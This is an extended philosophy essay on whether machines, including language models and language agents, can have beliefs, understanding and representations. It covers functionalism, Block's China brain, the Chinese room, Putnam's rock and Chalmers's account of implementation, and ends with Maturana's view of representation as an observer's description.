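Lewis proposes that we treat everyday psychology as a story of this kind. We collect the platitudes everybody knows about how perceptions, mental states and movements cause one another. We replace the mental words with variables, keep the words for stimuli and movements, and ask which states make most of the resulting story true. If neuroscientists found that a certain neural state occupies the role of pain, it would follow that pain is that neural state, just as it follows that X is Plum. Lewis allowed that different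 states might occupy the role in different organisms.

### A delivery robot

Suppose a robot carries parcels around an office building, where two corridors lead to room 12. In mental vocabulary, its psychology might go like this:

- Scanning a label for room 12 makes the robot want the parcel to be in room 12.
- A clear view down the east corridor makes it believe that the east corridor is open.
- If it has both the want and the belief, it acts by going east. If it has the want without the belief, it acts by going west.
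- Unloading the parcel in room 12 ends the want.

"Acts" needs care, because it normally means doing something on purpose, and a definition of wanting shouldn't rely on another mental word. So we describe only how the wheels move. With variables for the want and the belief, the theory becomes:

*There are states X and Y such that scanning a label for room 12 causes X, a clear view down the east corridor causes Y, X with Y makes the wheels carry the robot east, X without Y makes them carry it west, and unloading in room 12 ends X.*

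No mental words are left in this small theory. According to it, a robot wants the parcel in room 12 if it has two such states and is in X. We could then define acting as moving because of X and Y, so a robot that rolls east because its brakes have failed isn't acting. An engineer who opens the robot might find that a memory slot holding the number 12 fills the role of X and a mark on a stored map fills that of Y. In a different robot, a peg and a lever could fill the same roles.

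That theory is too easy to satisfy, since two switches and a motor would do it. Block makes a similar point about pain: a machine with artificial skin, a brow and a tape-recorded "ouch" could satisfy a comparably short theory. But Lewis wanted the theory to include all the platitudes, and there are many more about belief. A woman who believes the east corridor is open can use that fact when she wants lunch or smells smoke, tell a visitor about it, and conclude that the painters must have finished. If the robot consults the mark on its map only when it is carrying parcels, the mark does little of what a belief does. It does much more if it also guides the robot to its charger, helps it answer visitors and changes when someone tells the robot the corridor has closed. Lewis required most of the platitudes to hold, but that rule doesn't determine exactly when the mark does enough to count as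 a belief.

### How much of human psychology belongs to the role?

We could also take the functional roles of mental states from the scientific study of human cognition. Block calls this psychofunctionalism. On this view, a machine could fit every commonsense platitude about a mental state and still lack it, because it might not match the many things scientists know about human minds that aren't common knowledge.

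*Deflating Deflationism* describes a well-known kind of experiment in which people study a list of words such as "bed", "rest" and "tired", and later confidently remember seeing "sleep", which wasn't on it. If a tendency to make this error is part of what remembering is, then a robot with a flawless record of the list doesn't remember it. Language models sometimes invent facts that fit the context, which might be a similar error, so a definition of memory that requires this tendency could in principle suit them better than the robot. People also tend to feel discomfort when they meet evidence against their beliefs. Some psychological theories make that discomfort part of belief, which would exclude a machine that updates its map without discomfort.

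The idea of a causal role doesn't determine which human regularities define a mental state and which merely accompany it. *Deflating Deflationism* calls this the specificity problem. Because of it, two functionalists can agree about everything a robot does and everything inside it, but disagree about whether it has beliefs.

Block argues that functionalists can't escape this difficulty. He calls a theory liberal if it ascribes mental states to things that lack them, and chauvinist if it denies them to things that have them. He asks us to imagine meeting Martians who trade with us, enjoy our films and write philosophy that we read. Psychologists then discover that Martian minds are built quite differently from ours, for example relying on calculation where we rely on memory. It would be absurd to say that Martians have never believed or wanted anything, but a psychofunctionalist whose science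 covers only humans seems committed to saying so. Block considers widening the science to cover all minds. That might work, but we would first need some idea of which creatures have minds.

Block finds the same problem with inputs and outputs. Describing them in terms of arms, legs and ears excludes intelligent creatures shaped like snakes. If we leave them unspecified, a rich enough sheikh could arrange Bolivia's economy so that its credits, debits and growth rates interact exactly as his own mental states do. Block treats it as given that this would not give the economy a mind. A chatbot's inputs and outputs may consist entirely of text, but another of his examples suggests that this alone doesn't rule out beliefs. He imagines a person who may still have beliefs despite being so badly burned that the best way he can communicate is by varying his brain waves in Morse code.

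### The nation of China

Block's most famous case against functionalism is also about liberalism. Suppose a table like the Coke machine's, but far larger, describes you. An artificial body stands in for yours, and a billion people in China, each with a two-way radio, stand in for your brain. Satellites display a letter for the current state. Each person has one simple job, such as "when the letter is G and input 17 arrives, send output 191 and change the letter to M". For an hour, the system goes through the same states you would, and its body does what yours would. According to Putnam's version of functionalism, it would have your mental states, including any pain you would be in. Block thinks there is at least serious doubt about whether it would feel anything.

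Critics have objected that a billion people would be far too few. Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, reports that Paul and Patricia Churchland put the minimum at 10^30,000,000. Nobody can picture a crowd that large, so we may have little reason to trust our intuitions about what it could feel. But Block's argument requires only that the system be possible in principle, and he would give the same reply to the objection that it would run too slowly. He also asks why speed should matter, since we might meet intelligent creatures whose conversations we could follow only with time-lapse photography.

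Putnam had tried to exclude such cases by stipulating that nothing that feels pain can have parts that can feel pain themselves. Block replies by imagining tiny people who fly spaceships that behave exactly like our elementary particles. Over several years of eating and breathing, your body comes to consist of these ships and their crews. You would presumably go on thinking and feeling as before. If so, the presence of little people inside a system isn't what makes the nation of China seem mindless.

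Block's nation of China example is chiefly an argument about conscious feeling. He concedes that if such a system matched us in everything that scientific psychology describes, it would share whatever mental states belong to psychology, and he can conceive of psychology explaining belief and desire. So someone could find it incredible that the nation of China has a headache and still accept that it believes it is raining. Block is more sceptical of a system that matches us only in the common-sense platitudes about the mind. He holds that if our only reason for ascribing a mind to something is that people built it to match us in that way, any deep difference in how it works is a reason for doubt.

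### Do the roles need living tissue?

In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, the philosopher Rosa Cao (2022) accepts that roles define mental states but doubts that roles can be separated from their materials as easily as these examples assume. She argues that the more a part has to do, the fewer materials can do it. Many materials can make a doorstop, but far fewer could make one that also had to conduct electricity and dissolve in water.

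She argues that parts of the brain have many jobs at once because evolution never separated processing information from keeping cells alive. The molecule ATP, for example, supplies cells with energy and also carries signals between them. Nitric oxide, a gas, spreads through brain tissue and affects cells without travelling along nerve fibres. Astrocytes, long thought merely to support neurons, help regulate the connections between them. This matters for the thought experiment in which surgeons replace your neurons one by one with chips and you keep talking as if nothing had happened. A chip that copied only a neuron's electrical pulses would leave out much of what the neuron does, and one that copied everything might have to be made of something very like a neuron.

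Cao also disagrees with Block about speed, because what a state does often depends on its timing. The mark on the delivery robot's map is no use if it appears an hour after the corridor closes.

Functionalists can answer that most of this detail doesn't belong to the roles they care about. The philosopher William Lycan thought it implausible that mental states are best identified with anything as specific as neuroanatomy. If a drug slightly altered how nitric oxide spreads in a woman's brain, but she still set her alarm, hurried for the bus and corrected anyone who got the time of her train wrong, she would still believe that it leaves at 9:15. Others have argued that a difference in one part of a system can compensate for a difference in another, so that the whole performs the same function. (Some philosophers draw a stronger conclusion from biology, that self-maintenance is itself part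 of the role.)

Cao's doubts are mainly about the full collection of states that make up a mind in everyday life. She is agnostic or even optimistic about very specific abilities under restricted conditions, because far fewer properties matter there, and she notes that artificial networks have had striking successes in such cases. Her argument therefore counts heavily against a computer having everything that goes on in a person worried about missing a train, but much less against the robot representing a corridor as open.

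### Beliefs stored as English sentences

Language agents are programs that surround a language model with memory files and instructions for using them. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that on most theories of belief and desire, such agents have both. Their main examples are the residents of Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. The language model these agents used is long obsolete, but the argument depends on how an agent's parts fit together.

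As an agent moved around Smallville, its program recorded its observations in a file as English sentences. The language model rated the importance of each memory, picked out the relevant ones, drew general conclusions from them and wrote a plan for the day, which the agent could revise as things happened. One agent's starting description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them, asked what activities they would like and used their answers in its plans.

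Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini identify the agent's belief that something is true with a sentence in its file saying so, and its desire for something with a sentence saying that it desires that thing. They apply three conditions from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Beliefs must be able to be true or false and desires satisfied or unsatisfied, both must have causal powers, and the generalizations of everyday psychology must be largely true of them. The sentences appear to meet these conditions. Fodor also hypothesized that people think in an inner language, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that for these agents the language of thought is English. They expect the same result on Lewis's version of functionalism, since the program's designers arranged for the sentences to work as the platitudes require. They acknowledge that a psychofunctionalist might disagree, because the agents' internal workings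 differ so much from those of people.

Storing beliefs in English makes the claim unusually easy to check. A researcher could delete the sentence about the party overnight and see whether the invitations stop the next day. If the invitations continued, the sentence wasn't playing the role of a desire, even if it was worded as one.

A sentence in an agent's file has no effect until the model reads it, and the model also relies on a great deal that isn't in the file. To plan a party, for example, it must somehow take into account that parties need guests, which presumably nobody wrote in the file. If the agent believes this, the belief must be somewhere in the model's weights or activations, where nobody can simply look it up. The file therefore contains, at best, a small and easily read part of what the agent believes.

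Block's doubt about systems built to match the platitudes also applies here. The designers labelled one file "memory" and had the model write "plans" because they were copying the everyday picture of a person. Lewis could answer that this history makes no difference if the states interact as beliefs and desires do. We should then want evidence of those interactions that doesn't depend on the labels.

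### Two ways to explain the beliefs away

In *Deflating Deflationism*, the philosopher Alex Grzankowski and three colleagues examine two strategies for showing that language models don't have the mental states they seem to have. One strategy appeals to the models' failures. If a student does well on his tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's, the tutor should suspect that he memorized the answers. Similarly, if a model solves a puzzle about what a character believes but fails when someone changes an incidental detail, we should become less confident that it can reason about beliefs.

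Grzankowski and colleagues accept that such failures can be evidence, but add that a system can have an ability and still fail to show it. Language models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". They receive the word as a few tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", so the trouble may be more like poor eyesight than poor counting. People make systematic errors too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah. Models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle whose answer is that the surgeon is the injured boy's mother. They gave that answer even when the riddle had been changed so that the mother was dead.

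We should accept these excuses only if their predictions hold up. If tokenization causes the miscounting, the same model should do much better when it receives the letters separately. If it doesn't, the failure is evidence against its ability to count. If we need a new excuse for every failure, the model is in the same position as the student.

The other strategy appeals to causes. One form of it holds that mental states are superfluous because a model's training to predict the next token already explains what it writes. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this explanation competes with one that cites mental states only if accepting one means rejecting the other. Predicting the next word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" is a small exercise in logic, and a model might get good at such predictions by learning to reason. "It predicts the next token" also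 fits any output, so we can't use it to work out which puzzles the model will solve. If the model can reason about other people's beliefs, it should solve new puzzles of that kind, and if it relies on superficial patterns, it should fail.

The other form of the strategy holds that models have the wrong kind of history to have any mental states. The linguist Emily Bender and colleagues argued in 2021 that a model's text has no communicative intent behind it, because its training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that a model might learn to represent what people think and want while learning to predict their words, or when developers train it on human preferences. Whether it does depends on what is inside the model, and its training history doesn't settle that.

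They do find one causal argument plausible. A model that writes "I am in pain" may do so because its training text contains many such sentences, and this explanation seems to compete with the explanation that it is in pain. Block had made a similar point about his artificial people, whose winces are best explained by somebody having designed them to mimic ours. The argument is weaker against belief. A model can copy a report of pain without having anything that works like pain, but to answer many unfamiliar questions about Paris correctly, it must contain something that carries information about Paris and can be put to different uses, which is a good part of what a belief does.

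Grzankowski and colleagues think it can be legitimate to ascribe states such as beliefs and desires to language models, provided we understand those states in an undemanding way. They call an internal state an "F-belief", after Fodor, if it has content and the causal role we expect of a belief. They urge more caution about consciousness and rational deliberation, so accepting their view doesn't commit anyone to saying that a model thinks a decision over.

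A critic may say that "F-belief" is only a technical term, and that no one doubted machines could satisfy some definition or other. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that F-belief picks out a kind of state that is both real and mental, even if human belief involves more. They may be right that the kind is real, since such states would support the same explanations wherever they occurred. Whether to count it as mental is less clear, and depends on the same choice about how finely to specify functional roles.

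### "It only does digital electronics"

Worden (2026) makes a blunter argument that would make comparing functional roles unnecessary. In *AI and World Models*, he writes that "the only thing that happens inside an LLM computer is digital electronics". He says this is a complete account of the events in the machine, and infers that it has no beliefs, feelings or intelligence. In his view, any intelligence lies in how people interpret the output.

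Even if the electronic account includes every physical event, other accounts can also be true, as with McCarthy's levels of description. A complete biography of Plum might never mention anyone called X, but Plum could still be guilty of the murder. Likewise, a description of a circuit may describe a belief without using the word "belief", if the circuit occupies the right role.

The same reasoning would apply to people. A sufficiently detailed account of the brain would mention ions, membranes and chemical transmitters, but not beliefs. If a complete electronic account of computers shows that they have no beliefs, then a complete electrochemical account of the brain shows that people have none either. A few philosophers would accept both conclusions, but Worden doesn't, because he assumes that people have beliefs and share them in conversation.

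A more serious version of the argument concerns causes. If the voltages are enough to produce every word a model writes, a belief seems to have nothing left to cause. Philosophers of mind have worried about the same problem with neurons for decades. Lewis's answer in both cases is that if the belief is the state of the circuit or of the neurons, it causes whatever that state causes.

Worden also has a better argument, which doesn't rely on electronics. He claims that people in conversation keep track of a stable stock of shared facts, whereas a language model has only patterns of words and can drift from one set of assumptions to another in the middle of a reply. He proposes adding a separate module of conventional software to represent the shared facts. Since that module would also run entirely on digital electronics, what he thinks language models lack must be a kind of organization that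 a computer could have. Researchers can look for it by testing whether a model's states stay stable and guide what it writes.

Showing that brains can have beliefs and computers can't requires identifying a relevant difference between them. One candidate, from Cao, is that brains are made of living tissue. Another is that neurons work the same way however anyone describes them, while a voltage counts as a 1 or a 0 only because engineers decided to treat it that way.

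## Does a computer compute and mean anything apart from its users?

Searle holds that people give meaning to both the words on a computer's screen and the 1s and 0s inside it. In 1980 he argued that a machine could run any program without understanding anything. In 1990 he added that whether a machine is running a program at all depends on how people interpret the machine. One can accept the first argument while rejecting the second.

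### Three kinds of intentionality

Suppose a woman believes that it is raining. Her belief is about the rain however anyone else interprets it, so Searle says that it has intrinsic intentionality. If she writes "It's raining" on a note, the ink is about the rain only because people use those marks that way, which Searle calls derived intentionality. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality*, he grounds the meaning of all language in the intrinsic intentionality of the mind. A drooping plant has no wants but behaves as if it wanted rain. Searle calls this "as if" intentionality, which isn't really intentionality.

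Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, treats everyday mental descriptions of machines as metaphors. People say that an automatic door "knows" when to open because of its photoelectric cell. He thinks they talk this way because tools serve human purposes, and that such remarks prove nothing about the door. A computer's printout can also derive meaning from the people who wrote the program and read the result.

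Dennett rejects the distinction between intrinsic and derived intentionality. In his view, natural selection gave our brain states their functions much as engineers give a machine's states theirs, so the meaning of our thoughts is no more basic than the meaning of a machine's states. Dietrich (*Computationalism*, 1990) similarly argues that if cognition is computation, then intentionality is almost commonplace, and both people and computers have it. Searle therefore needs a reason to think that a program couldn't give a machine's states the kind of meaning our thoughts have.

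### The Chinese room

In the 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. The story doesn't mention whether he ate it, but these programs could answer that he didn't, because they stored general information about restaurants. Supporters of what Searle called "strong AI" held that such a program literally understood the story.

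Searle, who can't read Chinese, imagines himself in a locked room with sheets of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. More sheets arrive, and the rules tell him which characters to send back, identifying characters only by shape. He doesn't know that the people outside call the sheets stories and questions, and call what he sends back answers. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of them. A computer running these rules as its program would do nothing more than he does, so Searle concludes that it wouldn't understand the stories either.

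The general argument goes like this:

- A program consists of rules for handling symbols by their form alone, that is, by their syntax.
- Minds have contents, or semantics.
- Syntax by itself isn't enough for semantics.
- So running a program isn't by itself enough for having a mind.

Searle accepts that machines can think, because he considers our brains to be machines that think. He says a device with a different chemistry might think too if it had the same causal powers as a brain. He denies only that anything could think simply because it ran the right program. His argument would also apply to a language model. Nobody wrote the model's rules by hand, but a person could in principle do its arithmetic on paper and produce a reply in Chinese without understanding it.

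Searle's critics at Berkeley answered that the man in the room is only one part of a system, which also includes the rulebook and the scratch paper, and that the system understands Chinese even though the man doesn't. Similarly, no single neuron in an English speaker's brain understands English. Searle replied that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, Searle argued, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

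McCarthy disagreed in *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), where he compares the man to Mr. Hyde and the memorized process to Dr. Jekyll, two characters who share one body. He agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but argues that Jekyll does if the process meets certain other conditions for understanding. If he is right, the man's honest report that he doesn't understand Chinese is evidence only about Hyde.

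Searle had considered a version of this answer and objected that the two subsystems in the man aren't remotely alike. The English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one has only rules about which squiggles follow which. He added that if inputs, outputs and a program between them were enough for understanding, his stomach would understand things too, since we can describe digestion as information processing. Functionalists can reply that they require states that interact as beliefs do, and nobody has found such states in a stomach. The hamburger objection is harder to answer, because a program that only matches characters with other characters seems to have nothing that connects any of them to food.

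### Adding a camera and legs

Researchers at Yale suggested connecting a computer's symbols to the world by putting the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Things in the world would then cause its symbols, and its symbols would cause movements. Searle points out that this suggestion concedes that handling symbols isn't enough. He also thinks the robot wouldn't help. If he sat inside it with his rulebook, some of the characters he received would come from the camera and some he sent out would move the legs, but to him they would all be only shapes.

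It isn't clear that the man's ignorance matters. Suppose that one character arrives whenever the camera faces an open corridor, and that it makes the robot walk toward the corridor. Someone who thinks that causal connections produce content would say that the character stands for an open corridor, whether or not the man inside knows it. The computer scientist Drew McDermott, whose book Akman (2003) reviews in *Reading McDermott*, holds that if symbols denote anything, they do so because the right kind of causal chains connect them to what they denote. But a thermometer's mercury is also causally connected to the temperature, so a defender of the robot still has to explain which connections are of the right kind.

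Searle also considered a program that simulates every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. He imagined a man opening and closing valves in a huge network of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse, and said that neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese. He thinks the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but leaves out the brain's causal power to produce understanding. He doesn't identify that power, however, and treats what else might have it as an empirical question. His positive view therefore gives us no test to apply to a machine.

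### The wall that runs a word processor

In the Chinese room argument, Searle assumed that a computer really runs a program. Ten years later, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he called this assumption a mistake.

A computer can be made of anything that people can treat as 0s and 1s, whereas a carburetor, whether brass or steel, has to produce certain physical effects. Two voltages work, and so do gates that cats pull open when they strain after mice, an example Searle takes from Block. Searle infers that, on the usual definition, everything is a computer. By that definition, the wall behind him is running Wordstar, a word processor of the time, because the wall contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements matches the program's structure.

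Searle thought a stricter definition of computation, perhaps one that requires causal relations among the program's states, could probably exclude the wall. But he didn't think it would show that brains are computers, because physical states would still count as 0s and 1s only if someone interpreted them that way. Scientists might find a pattern of events in his brain that matched a text editor step by step, but he thought the pattern would not be a computation by itself, just as a chair-shaped rock is not by itself a chair. He concluded that "the brain is a digital computer" has no clear sense and so isn't even false.

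### A stone that runs every machine

Putnam, who had by then rejected his own machine-table theory of the mind, gave something close to a proof of the claim about the wall in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988). He argued that every ordinary physical object runs every abstract machine that has a finite number of states and takes no input.

Take a stone. Light and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Over four minutes it passes through stages s1, s2, s3 and s4. Now take a machine whose whole table is "A leads to B, and B leads to A". If we define A as "s1 or s3" and B as "s2 or s4", the stone goes through A, B, A, B, just as the table requires. Other groupings make it run other machines during the same four minutes:

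| Time | Stone | Machine that alternates | Machine that never repeats | Machine that moves once and stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s1 | A | C | G |
| 12:01 | s2 | B | D | H |
| 12:02 | s3 | A | E | H |
| 12:03 | s4 | B | F | H |

If running the right machine of this sort were all it took to have a mind, the stone would have one. *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* draws the even stranger consequence that each of us would have every possible mind at once, since our brains would be running all these machines too.

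The online essay *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* objects that the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 would serve as well as the stone. We could match step 1 of any program with the number 1, step 2 with the number 2, and so on, but this would only list steps that somebody had already worked out. To read a document off Searle's wall, we would likewise have to know in advance what Wordstar would do.

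### Inputs that never came

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argues that Putnam's condition for a stone to run the machine is too weak. The stone's states only happened to come in the right order. A stone runs the machine only if it *would* go into B whenever it was in A. If a cloud had passed over at 12:01, the stone might have gone into a state that counts as neither A nor B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives the example of a rock that warms one degree at a time in the morning sun. In the evening the same rock might cool from the same temperature, so being at that temperature isn't what makes it warmer.

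Chalmers then shows that a small added condition makes Putnam's theorem almost true. The object must contain a clock, which runs through its states reliably whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. The clock makes each step reliable, and the dial provides further starting points, which we can match with any states in the machine's table that didn't come up during the run. Such an object runs every machine that takes no input. Chalmers concludes that these machines are too simple to describe a mind, because they follow a fixed path, while a person would have acted differently if circumstances had been different.

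Now suppose the machine takes an input, a tap on the stone that may come once a minute. A tap should switch the machine between A and B, and without one it should stay as it is. In a run where a tap comes every minute, the machine should go through A, B, A, B, and our old grouping still fits the stone. But if the second tap hadn't come, the machine should have stayed in B at 12:02. The stone hardly responds to taps, so it would have gone into s3 anyway, and s3 counts as A. We could count s3 as B instead, but then the grouping would be wrong for the run in which the tap did come. The stone therefore doesn't run this machine. A retractable ballpoint pen does, because each click moves the point in or out, and the point stays put between clicks.

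We could still cheat if the stone kept a separate scratch for every minute, showing whether it had been tapped. No two histories would then leave it in the same state, so we could label each state however the table requires. Chalmers proves that any object with such a record and a dial counts as running every machine with the same inputs and outputs. For example, suppose one machine answers 0 to every number, and another tests whether the number is prime and then answers 0 regardless. If we gave the first machine a dial and a record of its inputs, it would count as running the second.

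Chalmers's solution is to describe a machine by the states of its many parts and how each part affects the others. An object runs the machine only if it has separate physical parts that affect one another in the same way, including in combinations of states that never occur. An object could fake this only if every part recorded the previous state of every other part. With three parts, it would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10^47 times as large after 100 steps. Chalmers admits that his definition wrongly counts such enormous objects as running the machine, but no wall or stone is built this way.

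In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop responds with a more modest version of Putnam's claim, that any object can match the single run a machine makes on known inputs. If that run is enough to produce conscious experience, then everything has experience, unless experience also depends on what the machine would have done with other inputs. Chalmers acknowledges a related puzzle from the philosopher Tim Maudlin. If someone blocks a connection in an idle part of a system, the system can no longer respond to certain inputs, but it is hard to believe that its experience changes. This is a serious difficulty for computational theories of consciousness. It matters less for planning and deciding, because those words partly describe what a system would do in other circumstances. Adding is similar, in that a calculator with its display stuck at 12 isn't adding 5 and 7, because it would show 12 for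 any other numbers too.

The remaining disagreement between Searle and Chalmers looks partly verbal. Searle had granted that scientists could find a pattern in the brain that matches a program. Chalmers calls the right kind of causal pattern computation, while Searle reserves the word for a pattern that someone interprets. Functionalists can accept Searle's definition, since the causal roles that Lewis described don't require anyone to read 0s and 1s. Chalmers agrees that observers choose among the many computational descriptions that fit an object, but they don't choose which ones fit.

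### Computing without content

Chalmers's account still counts even a stone as computing, because a stone implements a machine with only one state. It also has trouble with malfunctions. If a broken calculator shows 13 for 5 plus 7, its causal structure matches some other function, so on this account it seems to be computing that function correctly.

Gualtiero Piccinini proposed the mechanistic account of computation to deal with such cases. In his view, a computing system is a mechanism whose parts have functions, as digestive organs do, and whose own function is to process certain physical states according to a rule. In a digital computer, these states are strings of digits. A digit here is a type of physical state, such as a voltage in a certain range, that the machine's parts respond to differently from other types. The rule depends only on the differences between digits, so a machine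 made of gears or marbles could follow it too. An ordinary stone doesn't compute, because its parts have no functions. The broken calculator miscomputes, because its function is to add and it fails to do so.

Piccinini (2018), in *Physical Computation*, argues that a system can compute without representing anything. Others, including Marcin Miłkowski, have also developed mechanistic accounts. They disagree with Fodor, whose slogan was that there is no computation without representation. If Fodor is right and a computer's states have meaning only for its users, then it also computes only for its users.

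A simple circuit shows how computation and meaning might come apart. Dewhurst, in *Rejecting the Received View*, considers one that behaves as follows:

| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 volts | 0 volts | 0 volts |
| 0 volts | 5 volts | 0 volts |
| 5 volts | 0 volts | 0 volts |
| 5 volts | 5 volts | 5 volts |

Suppose a circuit outputs 5 volts when both inputs are 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts stands for 1, the circuit is an AND gate, whose output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If 0 volts stands for 1, the same circuit is an OR gate, whose output is 1 when at least one input is 1. Nothing in the circuit makes either labelling the correct one. Dewhurst accepts that the circuit is neither an AND gate nor an OR gate until somebody labels the voltages. But it handles the voltages in the same way under both labellings, and he thinks this is enough to determine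 what it computes. If he is right, Searle was wrong to say that computing depends on us, although he was right that 1s and 0s do.

Searle could object that a calculator's parts have functions only because people built it for a purpose, so at least whether it miscomputes depends on people. That seems correct, but he claimed a much stronger dependence. The manufacturer's purposes are facts about the calculator's history, and nobody can turn a wall into a word processor just by describing it differently.

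Dewhurst thinks representation requires an observer. In one of his examples, two computers have the same internal structure and perform the same computation, but one plays chess and the other predicts the stock market, so we take their states to be about different things. He also borrows Dennett's example of a vending machine that accepts American quarters and can't distinguish them from Panamanian quarter-balboas, so the same internal state switches on for either coin. What that state represents depends on things like the country the machine is in and the coins it usually receives. Dewhurst infers that the state represents a coin only relative to an observer, though he calls his case just the beginning of an argument.

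But a country and its coins are part of the machine's surroundings, and they would be there if nobody were interpreting the machine. Many philosophers think that people's thoughts depend on their surroundings too. If the lakes and taps around a woman had always contained some other liquid that looked like water, her thoughts would have been about that liquid. Few would conclude that she needs an observer in order to think about it. A machine's sensors, history or surroundings might likewise give its states content without any help from its users. (The biologist Humberto Maturana places representation in the observer's description for a different reason, which has to do with how nervous systems work.)

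The chess computer and its twin do show that computation alone can't determine what a machine's states are about, since the two machines compute exactly the same thing. Searle argued similarly in 1980 that syntax isn't enough for semantics. A delivery robot can therefore be computing regardless of what anyone thinks of it, even if the mark on its map represents a corridor only to the engineers who read it. To show that the mark represents the corridor for the robot itself, we would need to find something besides computation that gives the mark that content.

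## Why did Maturana place representation in the observer's description?

In *Biology of Cognition*, the biologist Humberto Maturana (1970) argued that a nervous system doesn't operate on representations of the world. Someone who can see both an animal and its surroundings notices that the two match, and describes the match by saying that the animal's brain represents the surroundings. On this account, if the mark on the delivery robot's map represents a corridor only to the engineers who read it, the robot is no different in that respect from a person, whose brain represents corridors only in an observer's description.

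### The cat, the bird and the observer

Maturana writes that "anything said is said by an observer." Someone watching a cat stalk a bird can see both animals and work out how their movements relate. The cat's nervous system can't view the two from outside. Light changes the activity of cells in the cat's eyes, which changes the activity of other cells, some of which make muscles contract. The cat then moves, which changes the light reaching its eyes. Maturana claims that throughout this loop, the nervous system has access only to the activity of its own cells relative to one another.

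According to Maturana, a nerve cell responds to a pattern in the activity that reaches it, however the pattern arose. Two objects that produce the same pattern are therefore the same for the nervous system, even if an observer can easily tell them apart. Activity that begins in the eye also doesn't differ in kind from activity that begins inside the brain, so the nervous system can distinguish the two only by what accompanies them or what happens next.

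Only the observer has access to both the pattern and the bird, so only the observer can compare them and discover that the pattern occurs whenever a bird is nearby. Maturana concludes that "representation" describes a correspondence that the observer sees, and that this correspondence plays no part in how the nervous system works. He sometimes uses the word in a more limited sense, in which a state of the nervous system represents relations among the activities of the sensory cells. But such a state doesn't represent a world of birds and branches.

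Maturana found support in an experiment that Held and Hein published in 1963. They raised a kitten in darkness except when another cat carried it about in the light. The kitten saw its surroundings move past, but never because of its own steps, and it didn't learn to guide its movements by sight. Maturana takes this to show that seeing consists of correlations between moving and sensing. The experiment does show that a kitten's own movement matters for learning, but what the kitten acquires by moving could still be a representation of its surroundings.

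Maturana's bolder account of memory explains how a person could recognize a street without comparing it with a stored picture. He suggests that anything a person encounters for the first time produces an extra state, which we would call uncertainty, and that the encounter changes the nervous system so that this state doesn't occur next time. The street then feels familiar because the uncertainty is missing. If the state fails to occur on a first visit, the result is déjà vu. It is harder to see how this account would explain someone counting, with her eyes shut, the windows of a house she used to live in.

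### Triggers and instructions

Maturana calls the nervous system closed even though light enters the eye. He means that any change in the activity of its cells always leads to further changes in their activity, sometimes by way of muscles, surroundings and sense organs. *Biology of Language* (1978) compares the surroundings to the gap between two nerve cells. An observer who could stand in that gap would take the cell on one side for an output and the cell on the other for an input. On his view, we make the same mistake when we stand between a cat's paws and its eyes and describe its nervous system as receiving inputs and producing outputs. The comparison is strained, because the cat's surroundings can contain things that act independently, such as a bird that can fly off at any moment, and the gap between two nerve cells contains nothing like that.

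Maturana's other main premise is structural determination. He distinguishes a thing's organization (the relations among its parts that make it the kind of thing it is) from its structure (its actual parts and all the relations among them). Something that acts on a system only triggers a change, and the system's own structure determines what that change will be. The same coin releases a drink from one machine and starts the clock on another because the machines have different structures. Maturana (1978), in *Cognition*, argues that science can study only systems whose structure determines their changes, because otherwise a scientist would be like King Midas, whose touch turned everything to gold whatever it had been before. He infers that the environment never instructs an organism, and that talk of information passing into a brain is at best a metaphor.

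The premise is plausible, but it doesn't fully support Maturana's conclusion. A photographic film darkens because of its own chemistry, and a different film would respond differently to the same light, but the picture still depends on the scene in front of the camera. A system's structure can make its states vary reliably with something outside it, and people often mean only this when they say that the system takes in information.

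### The pilot's surprise

Maturana used the same comparison in all three works. A pilot lands in thick fog, seeing nothing outside the cockpit and only keeping his instrument readings within certain limits. When he climbs out, his wife and friends congratulate him on the flight and landing. He is puzzled and says he didn't fly or land, because all he did was keep some dials in the right positions.

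The pilot stands for the nervous system, and his friends for the observer, who can see both the plane and the runway. Maturana adds that the same events could happen inside the plane in quite different surroundings, as they do in a flight simulator. The runway affects what the pilot does only through the dials.

The pilot resembles the man in Searle's Chinese room, but Searle thought the man lacked something that a Chinese speaker's brain has. Maturana thought every brain is in the pilot's position, and that anyone who talks about flights and runways does so as an observer.

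### The exclusion of machines is a separate claim

So far the argument applies equally to brains and computers. A computer's circuits also respond only to the states of other circuits, and someone has to look at both the robot's map and the building to discover that they correspond. If Maturana is right, "the robot represents the corridor" and "the cat represents the bird" are both an observer's descriptions, so his argument can't show that machines lack something brains have.

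Maturana thought the idea of representation suited machines better than living things. He imagines two teams of thirteen workers, each building a house. The first team has a leader with a book of plans, which shows the walls, the pipes and the finished house. In the second team, every worker has a copy of the same book, which contains only instructions for what to do in each position and in each relation to the other workers. It has no drawing of a house and no word for one. Both teams build the same house, but only the first team's plans represent it, even though an observer can see from the start what the second team is building.

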